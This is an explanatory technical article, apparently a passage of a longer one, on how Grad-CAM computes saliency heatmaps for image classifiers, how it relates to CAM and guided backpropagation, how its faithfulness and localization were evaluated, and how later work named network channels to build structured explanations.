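# Grad-CAM heatmaps and how they are turned into structured explanations

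## What a heatmap is and what a structured explanation adds

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) shows which parts of an image raised a neural network's score for a given label. It produces a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which is a grid of numbers laid over the image, with higher numbers where the method finds more evidence for the label. Researchers at Virginia Tech and Georgia Tech introduced Grad-CAM in 2016 for convolutional neural networks, then the standard networks for recognising images. It belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of trained models understandable to people. Since 2017, researchers have also used its heatmaps, or the network activity from which it computes them, to build explanations with more parts, including named visual properties, graphs, logical rules and written reports.

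*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced the method, illustrates it with a photograph of a cat and a dog. Two of the network's possible labels fit the picture: "tiger cat" (a cat with a striped coat) and "boxer" (the dog's breed). Someone who wants to understand the label "tiger cat" might ask where in the picture the evidence lies. They might also ask what the evidence is (the stripes, the ears, the furniture), how much each feature contributed, and whether the stripes counted only in combination with a cat's face. They would probably also want to know what would change the answer, for instance whether the network would still choose that label if the cat were plain grey.

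Grad-CAM's heatmap for "tiger cat" covers the cat and leaves out the dog, which shows where the evidence for the label is but very little else. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that the coarse map leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" for this animal. A bright patch over the cat's flank could mean that the network used the stripes, the fur colour or the outline of the body. Later work on concepts, including *CRAFT* (2022) and *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025), starts from the same criticism that such maps locate the evidence without identifying it. The numbers in the grid give an amount for each location, not for each property, such as stripes or fur colour.

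### How a convolutional network scores an image

A computer represents a colour image as a grid of pixels with three numbers each. A convolutional layer slides small filters across this grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by learned weights and adds up the results, and a rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces negative sums with zero. Each learned filter is called a channel. The grid of its responses across the image is its feature map, and the response at one position is an activation. Many networks also shrink the grid by pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The next layer applies its own filters to all the feature maps from the previous layer, so later channels can respond to combinations of what earlier channels detected.

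*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network that turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 after the first layer, and 256 maps of 6 by 6 after the last convolutional layer. Zeiler and Fergus looked for the image patches that activated individual channels most strongly. Second-layer channels responded to corners and to edges with particular colours, third-layer channels to textures such as mesh, fourth-layer channels to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer channels to whole objects in varied poses. The patches for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have nothing in common, but the channel was responding to the grass in the background.

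In a network of this kind, fully connected layers follow the convolutional ones. Each of their units combines all the activations from the layer before, so the spatial layout is lost. The last layer outputs one score, or logit, per class. The softmax then turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A class's probability can therefore rise just because the scores of other classes fell. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used scores rather than probabilities to generate typical images of a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Grad-CAM also starts from the score.

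A gradient is the set of rates at which an output changes in response to a small change in each input, with the others held fixed. The backpropagation algorithm computes all these rates in one backward pass through the network. Training uses gradients with respect to the network's weights to adjust those weights. Explanation methods keep the weights fixed and take gradients with respect to the pixels or the activations.

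Simonyan and colleagues explain the idea through a simpler model. Suppose the score for class $c$ were a weighted sum of the pixel values $I$, plus a constant: $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$. The size of each weight would then be the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

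The gradient $w$ acts as the weights, but the approximation holds only for small changes. A large gradient at a pixel means that a slight change there would move the score, but not that the pixel's current value contributed much or that removing the whole cat would make the score drop sharply.

### Heatmaps before Grad-CAM

The simplest heatmap is this gradient drawn as a picture. For each pixel, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value among the three colour channels. Computing the map takes one backward pass and needs no labels beyond those used in training. Because the map uses absolute values, a pixel that would lower the score if brightened looks the same as one that would raise it. The maps carried information about location, although nobody had trained the network to locate anything. In the 2013 ImageNet contest for locating objects, boxes derived from them had an error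 of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner.

Raw pixel gradients look noisy. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which produces much sharper images by changing how the signal passes back through each ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at units whose input was negative on the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also discards every negative value in the backward signal, which removes the influence of units that would have lowered the activation under study. Springenberg and colleagues note that the result is no longer a true gradient. For the image of the cat and dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that the guided maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" are very similar, each full of fine detail from both animals, so a reader can learn little from them about the evidence for one label in particular.

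Occlusion tests which parts of an image matter without using gradients. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over the image and recorded the network's output at each position. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, the label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball in view. This comes closer than any gradient map to showing what would change the answer, at least for one square patch at a time. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to lettering, but the class probability depended most on the wheel, which shows why strong activity is a poor guide to importance. Occlusion requires a lot of computation because the network must run again for every position of the square.

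### Class Activation Mapping

Grad-CAM builds directly on Class Activation Mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). CAM relies on a network that computes class scores in only two steps after its last convolutional layer. The network first averages each feature map (global average pooling), then a single linear layer turns these averages into class scores.

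Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of positions in the grid, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out the constant term, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero, the class score is

$$S^c = \sum_k w^c_k \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \right)$$

The order of addition makes no difference to a finite sum, so the sum over positions can move to the outside:

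$$S^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \left( \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} \right)$$

The bracket now holds one number for each position, and the grid of these numbers is the class activation map. Its average is exactly the class score. (Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a sum instead of an average, which only rescales the map.)

For example, suppose a two-by-two grid has two channels, one for stripes and one for dog snouts. The stripe channel has an activation of 4 in the top left, the snout channel has 8 in the bottom right, and all other activations are zero. The weights for "tiger cat" are 3 for stripes and −0.5 for snouts. The channel averages are 1 and 2, so the score is 3 − 1 = 2. The map has 12 in the top left, −4 in the bottom right and zeros elsewhere, so its average is also 2. For this kind of network, the map shows exactly how the score divides among positions in the last feature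 maps. It is less precise about pixels, because each position draws on a wide patch of the image and the method enlarges the small grid to cover the picture.

CAM maps depend on the class, while guided backpropagation maps mostly do not. In a photograph of a domed building, the CAM map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. CAM also located objects better than pixel gradients did. On ImageNet's validation images, its localization error was 43.0% with a modified GoogLeNet, a common network at the time, compared with 50.6% for gradients on the original GoogLeNet.

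CAM works only on networks that end in global average pooling followed by a single linear layer, and most networks of the period ended in fully connected layers. Zhou and colleagues had to replace those layers and retrain the networks. This usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points, but for AlexNet, an older network, the classification error rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and they needed two extra convolutional layers to recover most of the loss. Someone who wants to explain a network already in use therefore gets an explanation of a different, retrained network. Networks that write captions or answer questions about pictures do not have the required ending. Grad-CAM removes this restriction by computing the channel weights from gradients instead of taking them from a linear layer.

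### What a structured explanation adds

The inner sum in CAM adds the contributions of all channels at a position. A value of 12 might come from one stripe detector or from ten weaker channels for fur, ears and whiskers, and the map would look the same. The separate terms are available inside the network before they are added.

A structured explanation is made of distinct elements, such as named concepts, a graph of image regions or a set of rules, and shows what each element contributed or how the elements relate. A concept here is a visual property that a person could name, like stripes or a beak, tied to a channel or a weighted combination of channels.

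*Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) shows both kinds of explanation side by side for a photograph of a skin lesion. The Grad-CAM map is a diffuse glow. The researchers' own system classifies the lesion as melanoma with a probability of 99.15% and lists three concepts, which they describe as "pigment-pattern-like", "lesion-boundary-like" and "dark-lesion-like". Boxes mark where each concept appears, and a bar chart gives its importance. The researchers trained the system without these names and added them afterwards. The bar chart explains a new classifier that they trained on the activations of an existing network, not that network's original decision.

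Post-hoc methods, which explain a trained model without altering it, can also measure how much a concept contributed to a prediction. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) includes a photograph of an ox that a network mislabelled as a dalmatian, and calculates that the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the "dalmatian" score. A heatmap of the same error would mark the animal's hide without showing which feature of the hide mattered.

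Combinations of features are harder to show with a heatmap. Suppose a network gives "tiger cat" a high score only when stripes and pointed ears occur together. A heatmap can mark both places, but it cannot record that neither is enough alone, whereas a rule could. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) observe in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that heatmap explanations rest on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. Their paper is about language models, but the argument also applies to images. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of concept methods, likewise concludes that heatmaps do not allow deeper analysis of the relations between concepts.

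A tidy list of concepts is easy to produce, however, and may have nothing to do with the network. An explanation is grounded in the model when its parts come from the explained model's activations, weights or responses, and someone can check the parts against them. (Hossain and colleagues use "concept grounding" to mean locating a concept in the image.) *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) makes a similar distinction. It calls a justification "third-person" if it comes from an additional model trained on explanations that people wrote or drew, and "first-person" if it presents evidence of the original model's decision process without an additional model. For example, a caption generator trained on human descriptions of cats would mention stripes even if the classifier had not used them.

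Schut (2025) warns in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* that neural networks can encode many features by chance that play no part in their decisions. Grounding an explanation in the activations, for example by finding stripes there, therefore does not show that the score depends on those features.

### Faithfulness and the insertion and deletion tests

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because people who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. Improved user performance is also weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is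 wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the more convincing explanations would accompany the correct answers, even though none of the highlights would reflect what the model computed. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since any simplification loses something, and they want researchers to measure faithfulness by degrees.

The same problem affects the popular method of scoring heatmaps by comparing them with boxes that people drew around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues observe that a network may recognise cars partly by the road beneath them, so a heatmap that correctly marks the road loses points because the box contains only the car.

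An alternative is to change the image and measure how the output changes. In the deletion test, a program blanks out the pixels in batches, from the highest heatmap value to the lowest, and records the probability of the class after each batch. If the highest values mark the pixels that mattered, the probability drops early and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good heatmap produces an early rise and a large area. On ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 network, Grad-CAM scored 0.123 for deletion and 0.677 for insertion. RISE, a heatmap method that runs the network on thousands of randomly masked copies of the image, did better on both, with scores of 0.108 and 0.727.

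These scores depend on how the program removes or restores pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a network might classify an oval region revealed on a plain canvas as a balloon, so they start insertion from a blurred image to reduce such effects. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts with the real image and stays close to it at first, while insertion starts from an artificial one. The same paper reports that insertion favors spread-out maps and deletion favors sharp ones, so a method can rank high on one test and low on the other. *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (Pham, 2023), a survey of the CAM family, reports that other researchers have shown both scores are easy to inflate artificially. Researchers also have no direct measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026)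 still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, which researchers approach through proxies that rest on differing assumptions.

For structured explanations, the tests work on concepts instead of pixels. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) gives every named concept its own heatmap. It removes the top-ranked concepts to see whether the decision depended on them, and inserts them to see whether they are enough to restore it. Hossain and colleagues also compare removing concepts by rank with removing them at random, a control that pixel tests often lack.

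## How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap, 2016 to 2017

Grad-CAM computes its channel weights from gradients, so it can compute them for any network whose class score is a differentiable function of its feature maps. Selvaraju and colleagues released the original paper in October 2016 and a conference version in October 2017, and a longer journal version later added some experiments. All three versions use the same short computation.

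### The computation, step by step

Grad-CAM first runs a forward pass on the image and saves the feature maps of one convolutional layer (after the ReLU) and the score $y^c$ (before the softmax) for the class $c$ that the user wants to explain. The user can choose any class, including one that the network ranked low.

Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, where Selvaraju and colleagues expected the best compromise between meaningful features and spatial detail. Their maps for "tiger cat" became steadily worse as they moved to earlier layers of VGG-16, a standard network that ends in fully connected layers. In a 200-layer residual network, most neighbouring layers gave similar maps, but the method failed to locate the animals when the researchers moved back past the points where the network shrinks its feature grid.

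Next comes a backward pass. Backpropagation starts with a gradient of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for every other class, works back to the chosen layer and stops there. It produces one gradient for every activation in that layer. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over all $Z$ positions in each feature map:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The average $\alpha^c_k$ is the weight of channel $k$ for class $c$. It is positive if raising all of the channel's activations slightly and equally would raise the class score, and negative if doing so would lower the score. Grad-CAM uses the same kind of linear approximation that Simonyan and colleagues applied to pixels, but it approximates only the layers after the feature maps and gives each map a single slope.

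The program then multiplies each feature map by its channel weight, adds the results position by position, and sets negative sums to zero with a ReLU:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij} \right)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because they wanted only evidence for the class, and they expected negative values to belong to other objects in the picture. In their tests on ImageNet, removing it raised the localization error from 59.65% to 74.98%.

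The last step rescales the values of the grid $L^c$ and enlarges it from the small size of the feature maps to the size of the image. Bilinear interpolation fills in the new pixels with weighted averages of the nearest grid values. The whole method takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, typically at most a tenth of the computation needed to cover the image patch by patch.

*Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (fchollet, 2020), an example for the Keras programming library, implements the whole method in a few lines of code. It removes the softmax, averages the gradients, forms the weighted sum, cuts off negative values and divides by the maximum. It then colours the map and adds it to the photograph at 40% strength. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the network's two highest scores are 4.61 for "chow" (a dog breed) and 4.38 for "Egyptian cat". Changing one number in the code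 switches the heatmap from one class to the other.

### Why the channel weights match CAM's

In a network that CAM can explain, the class score is a weighted sum, with weights $w^c_k$, of the averages of the feature maps. Each activation $A^k_{ij}$ therefore enters the score exactly once, multiplied by $w^c_k / Z$, and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

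which is the same at every position. The average of $Z$ equal numbers is that number, so

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{w^c_k}{Z} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

Grad-CAM's channel weights are thus CAM's weights divided by $Z$. Since $Z$ is the same for every channel, the weighted sum is CAM's map divided by $Z$, and rescaling the map for display removes this factor. The only other difference is the ReLU. GoogLeNet already has the final layers CAM requires, and Selvaraju and colleagues measured identical localization errors for the two methods on it, 60.09% for the network's first guess and 49.34% for its first five.

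Dividing by $Z$ also makes the values in Grad-CAM's grid, before the ReLU, add up to the class score, whereas CAM's values average to it. Neither relation generally holds when fully connected layers follow the feature maps. The gradient then describes only how the score responds to small changes in the current activations, so the weighted sum estimates where the evidence lies rather than splitting the score exactly among locations.

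### A worked example with three channels

Suppose a network has three 2×2 feature maps, followed by averaging and a linear layer with no constant term. One map responds to stripes, one to ears and one to grass. Each map is active at a single position, and the class is "tiger cat".

| Channel | Activation | Class weight $w$ | Average activation | Contribution to the score | Channel weight $\alpha$ | Value added to the map |
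|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 4, top left | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4, top left |
| Ear | 8, top left | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 2, top left |
| Grass | 4, bottom right | −2 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 | −2, bottom right |

The class score is 4 + 2 − 2 = 4. The weighted sum of the feature maps is 6 at the top left, −2 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, and these values also add up to 4. The ReLU then sets the −2 to 0, so only the 6 remains.

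The finished heatmap shows one bright corner, but not the separate contributions of 4 from stripes, 2 from the ear and −2 from grass. The program gets these contributions by multiplying each feature map by its channel weight, then adds them together. Anyone who saved them before the addition would still need to find out what each channel responds to, because channels in a real network are identified only by number.

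### What each step discards

| Step | What disappears | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Using the last layer's small grid | Fine position | The stripes and the ear share one cell, a quarter of the image |
| Averaging the gradients | Differences in a channel's effect between positions | Nothing, because each channel's gradient is the same everywhere |
| Adding the channels | Channel identity, and any cancellation at the same position | 4 and 2 become 6 |
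| Applying the ReLU | Negative evidence | −2 becomes 0 |
| Dividing by the maximum | Absolute size | 6 becomes 1 |

How much fine position a heatmap loses depends on the network. *Remembering for the Right Reasons* (2020), which uses Grad-CAM with several networks, lists maps of 13 by 13 cells for AlexNet and 7 by 7 for ResNet18. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell in a 7 by 7 map is 32 pixels wide, and smooth enlargement hides how coarse the grid is. When Selvaraju and colleagues used 14 by 14 maps as starting points for outlining objects, the maps failed to mark the bicycles in one picture, perhaps because the frames were too thin for the grid.

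Averaging the gradients loses no information in CAM's architecture, but it can in others. For example, if raising a channel's activation at the top left would increase the score at a rate of 2, and raising it at the bottom right would decrease the score at the same rate, the average is zero. The channel then contributes nothing to the heatmap, even though the score depends on it.

Positive evidence at the same location can cancel negative evidence before the ReLU. If the grass in the example were at the top left with the stripes and the ear, the three terms would add up to 4 there, leaving no negative value for the ReLU to remove. With the grass at the bottom right, changing its class weight from −2 to −8 would lower the score from 4 to −2 but leave the heatmap the same.

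Dividing by the maximum makes weak evidence look as bright as strong evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered the photograph of the cat and the dog so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell to about $10^{-20}$ and that of "tiger cat" to less than $10^{-16}$, but the heatmaps for these two classes still marked the dog and the cat. The researchers present this as robustness to misleading images. It also shows that a class can have a clear heatmap even when the network assigned it almost no probability.

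### Guided Grad-CAM

Guided Grad-CAM adds the fine detail of guided backpropagation to the heatmap. It enlarges the heatmap to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation output. For "tiger cat", the result shows the cat's stripes, pointed ears and eyes, and leaves out the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried deconvolution, an earlier, similar method from Zeiler and Fergus, but found that it left visible artefacts.

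The fine detail in a Guided Grad-CAM picture comes from guided backpropagation, which also draws the cat's stripes when the chosen class is "boxer". Grad-CAM contributes a soft mask over the cat. Visible stripes inside the mask therefore do not show that the stripes raised the score for "tiger cat" more than the fur between them did, although the picture makes it look that way.

### Maps from negated gradients

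Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a version that looks for evidence against a class. It puts a minus sign before the gradient and leaves the rest of the computation unchanged:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} -\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

In the three-channel example, the weights become −1 for stripes, −0.25 for the ear and 0.5 for grass. The sum is −6 at the top left and 2 at the bottom right, so the ReLU now removes the corner with the cat and keeps the grass. If the ordinary and negated maps are not rescaled separately, together they recover all the values the ReLU discarded, but not the separate channels.

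The researchers call these maps counterfactual explanations because removing the regions they mark should make the network more confident in the class. This holds exactly in the example, where removing the grass would raise the score from 4 to 6. In a deep network, it is a prediction based on gradients. The paper illustrates it with a picture of a cat and a dog but doesn't test it by removing the marked regions.

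### Finding objects on ImageNet

The ImageNet localization challenge requires a label and a box around the object. To get a box from a heatmap, Selvaraju and colleagues kept the values above 15% of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected patch. The networks had been trained on labels alone, without boxes. One rival method, contrastive marginal winning probability (c-MWP), passes probabilities back through the network instead of gradients. All figures in the table are error rates on the validation images, and top-5 means the network had five guesses.

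| Method, on VGG-16 | Top-1 localization error | Top-5 localization error | Top-1 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradients | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |
| c-MWP | 70.92% | 63.04% | 30.38% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| CAM, after altering and retraining the network | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |

Grad-CAM clearly beat the two other methods that leave the network unchanged. Its small lead over CAM for the first guess reflects the networks' labelling accuracy more than the quality of the maps, because an answer counts as correct only if both the label and the box are right. With Grad-CAM, both were right for 43.49% of images and the label was right for 69.62%, so the box was right in about 62% of the correctly labelled images, compared with about 64% for CAM. Grad-CAM's practical advantage is that it reaches about the same quality without retraining the network or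 making it less accurate.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, criticise this measure for mixing classification with localization. They also object to fixed thresholds like the 15% used here, because the best threshold depends heavily on the data and the network. When they gave CAM and five later methods the same amount of tuning data and scored each at its own best threshold, the later methods were not much better than CAM. They did not test Grad-CAM, but *Region-CAM* (2025), which introduces a newer method of the same family, confirms that the threshold affects results on VGG-16. The new method still located objects better than Grad-CAM at every threshold tried.

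A good localization score is evidence that a map finds the object, but only weak evidence that it reflects how the network reached its answer. In the original paper's tests of design choices, taking the absolute value of each gradient lowered Grad-CAM's localization error from 59.65% to 58.19%, even though this turns evidence against a class into evidence for it. In the three-channel example, the change would highlight the grass. As Selvaraju and colleagues note, most ImageNet pictures contain objects of only one class, so the test does little to penalize a map that confuses classes.

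Selvaraju and colleagues also used the maps to train a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to an object or the background. The network needs rough starting regions, and they replaced those from CAM with regions from Grad-CAM on an unmodified VGG-16. The overlap with the true outlines rose from 44.6% to 49.6% on the PASCAL VOC 2012 images. The gain is useful for segmentation, but the two sets of maps again came from different networks.

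### The pointing game

The pointing game uses only the highest point of a heatmap and counts a hit if that point falls on an object of the given class. It requires no box or threshold. The original version tests only classes that are present in the picture, so a method's score doesn't drop if it also highlights something for absent classes.

Selvaraju and colleagues therefore changed the rules so that correctly rejecting an absent class counted as a hit. They computed maps for the network's five most likely classes and allowed each method to reject a class if the highest value in its map fell below a threshold. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%. The change is sensible, but the result depends on the threshold chosen for each method, and Grad-CAM was compared only with c-MWP. The result also depends on the absolute size of the values, which the rescaled heatmap doesn't show.

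Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi later ran the pointing game under its original rules in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019). On the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images, Grad-CAM scored 86.6% and c-MWP scored 79.9% with VGG-16, but with ResNet-50 they scored 90.4% and 90.7%. Always pointing at the centre of the picture scored 69.6%, so much of any method's score on these photographs comes from the subject usually being in the middle. On a harder subset, the centre scored 42.4% and Grad-CAM with VGG-16 scored 74.0%. These results are good evidence that Grad-CAM can find objects, but its lead over c-MWP depends on the network.

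### Two studies with crowd workers

For the first study, Selvaraju and colleagues chose photographs containing objects of exactly two classes and made a visualization for one class at a time. They asked 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which of the two classes each visualization depicted. They visualized each of 90 image-class pairs in four ways and collected nine answers per visualization. Workers chose correctly 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation.

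Guessing between two options would be right about 50% of the time, so the improvement of almost 17 percentage points is over a method that did worse than guessing. Guided Grad-CAM was only about 11 points better than guessing, and workers still chose the wrong class in more than a third of cases. The comparison supports the claim that the coarse mask adds information about the class, but the study did not include the plain heatmap, which is what most people now mean by Grad-CAM.

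The second study tested whether explanations help people recognise the better of two networks. VGG-16 was more accurate than AlexNet on the task, with a mean average precision (a score out of 100) of 79.09 against 69.20. The researchers used only pictures that both networks had labelled correctly. Fifty-four workers saw an explanation from each network and rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to +2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable). The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

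Workers could thus identify the stronger network from explanations alone, but they could also do so with guided backpropagation, and Guided Grad-CAM raised the score by only 0.27 over a four-point range. It is also hard to know what the workers were responding to, because the study compared only one pair of networks. VGG-16's pictures may have looked more like the object, which would make them more plausible without making them more faithful.

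### Agreement with occlusion

To test faithfulness more directly, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs and recorded how much the class score changed. They then compared the ranking of the patches by that change with their ranking in each heatmap, using rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
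|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

Grad-CAM scores higher than the earlier methods, and the researchers conclude that it is more faithful to the network. But its correlation with the occlusion results is low, at 0.254, and for many patches the heatmap's ranking was a poor guide to what happened when the patch was covered. Part of the disagreement may come from occlusion, whose results depend on the size of the patch. For their example pictures, the researchers tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. The results are much stronger evidence for the ranking of methods than for the reliability of any single heatmap.

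### Captions and questions about pictures

Grad-CAM needs only a differentiable output, so Selvaraju and colleagues could also apply it to networks that write captions, by taking the gradient of the caption's log probability. For a caption that mentioned a man and a pizza, the heatmap highlighted both but not a woman nearby, whom the caption did not mention. In a larger test, they used a second system to draw boxes around parts of a picture and describe each one. They then computed heatmaps for these descriptions in a captioning network that had never received boxes. The average heatmap value inside the described box was 3.27 times the average outside it for Grad-CAM, 2.32 times for guided backpropagation and 6.38 times for Guided Grad-CAM.

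Grad-CAM had more difficulty with single words. In the journal version, Selvaraju and colleagues report that for words naming objects in 1,000 captioned photographs from the COCO collection, the highest point of the heatmap fell on the right object only 30.0% of the time. Fong and colleagues found that always pointing at the centre scored 27.8% on COCO photographs. The two tests used different pictures and rules, but the comparison suggests that the result for words is weak.

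The researchers also studied a network that answers questions about pictures. For a question about the colour of a red fire hydrant with a yellow cap, the heatmap covered the red lower part for the answer "red" and the cap for "yellow". The rank correlation between this network's heatmaps and occlusion maps was 0.60, much higher than for the image classifiers, compared with 0.42 for guided backpropagation. The correlation with maps of where people looked to answer the same questions was only 0.136. This is above chance, but agreement with people measures only plausibility.

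### Mistakes and the doctor and nurse classifier

Heatmaps can make a wrong answer easier to understand. VGG-16 labelled one photograph of a volcano "sandbar". The heatmap for "sandbar" highlighted the foreground, while the one for "volcano" highlighted the volcano. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude from such cases that some seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations. These selected examples show how a person might use the method, but not how often it helps.

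Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each. It did well on other pictures from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy on a gender-balanced test set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hair, and the network mislabelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. Men appeared in 78% of the training pictures of doctors, and women appeared in 93% of those of nurses.

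The researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose to 90%. In their examples, the new heatmaps marked a white coat and stethoscope for a doctor and short sleeves for a nurse.

The improvement is good evidence that the training pictures were part of the problem. It is weaker evidence for Grad-CAM, because a list of the misclassified people could have led to the same diagnosis, and nobody tried to find the fault without heatmaps to compare the results. The maps marked only faces and hair, and the researchers had to infer that these stood for gender. But they acted on that inference and the network improved as they expected, which is a more demanding check than asking whether a heatmap looks right.

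## The first names for channels, 2017 to 2018

Grad-CAM computes a weighted feature map $\alpha^c_k A^k$ for every channel $k$ before adding them up. A program can keep these maps separate as the start of a structured explanation, but it still needs names for the channels. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels. In 2017 and 2018, several groups of researchers found ways to name channels using images or descriptions that people had labelled.

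### Matching channels to labelled regions

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) named channels by comparing their strongest responses with regions that people had outlined. It merged several labelled image collections into one, Broden, whose labels cover scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

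The program runs the network on every image in Broden and collects each channel's activations at all positions. It finds the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of channel $k$'s activations exceed, enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, and marks the pixels that reach the threshold. This gives a mask $M_k(x)$ for each image $x$. The program then compares the masks with the labelled regions $L_c(x)$ of every concept $c$:

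$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

This score, intersection over union, is the number of pixels in both the mask and the region divided by the number in at least one of them. Bau and colleagues accept a concept as a channel's name if the score is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, they keep only the one with the highest score.

A threshold of 0.04 is low. If a channel's masks and a concept's regions cover equal areas, an overlap of less than 8% of each area is enough. The threshold is low partly because the 0.5% rule keeps the masks small. For a concept that covers 5% of all pixels, even a channel whose masks lie entirely on the concept scores only about 0.1. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed how many channels got a name but not how networks ranked against each other. The choice of threshold is therefore less of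 a concern for comparing networks than for relying on the name of a single channel.

Crowd workers checked the names for AlexNet's channels by looking at 15 images per channel, with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and judging whether a phrase described most of the patches. In the last convolutional layer, they agreed with names that people had written for 194 of the 256 channels. Among those 194, they accepted 71% of Network Dissection's names, while a second group of workers accepted 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of Network Dissection's names, because Broden has too few words for simple patterns.

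The workers saw only the strongest responses, so they could not tell whether a channel also responded more weakly to something else. Researchers also have no standard way to judge a name. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists about a dozen scores they have used, including overlap, accuracy and correlation.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single channels are the right thing to name. They replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them, using a rotation that a later layer could undo exactly. The number of distinct concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%. Single channels therefore match human concepts far better than random mixtures do, although carefully chosen mixtures might do better still.

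Some channels do not fit one name. Bau and colleagues show one channel in GoogLeNet that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to both white ellipsoids and jets. Keeping only the top label for each channel hides this. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes two ways to address the problem. Fong and Vedaldi represented a concept by a weighted combination of channels and found that this matched the concept better than any single channel. Mu and Andreas kept the single channel but gave it a compound name, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which raised the overlap score. Compound names are more accurate but harder to use in a short explanation.

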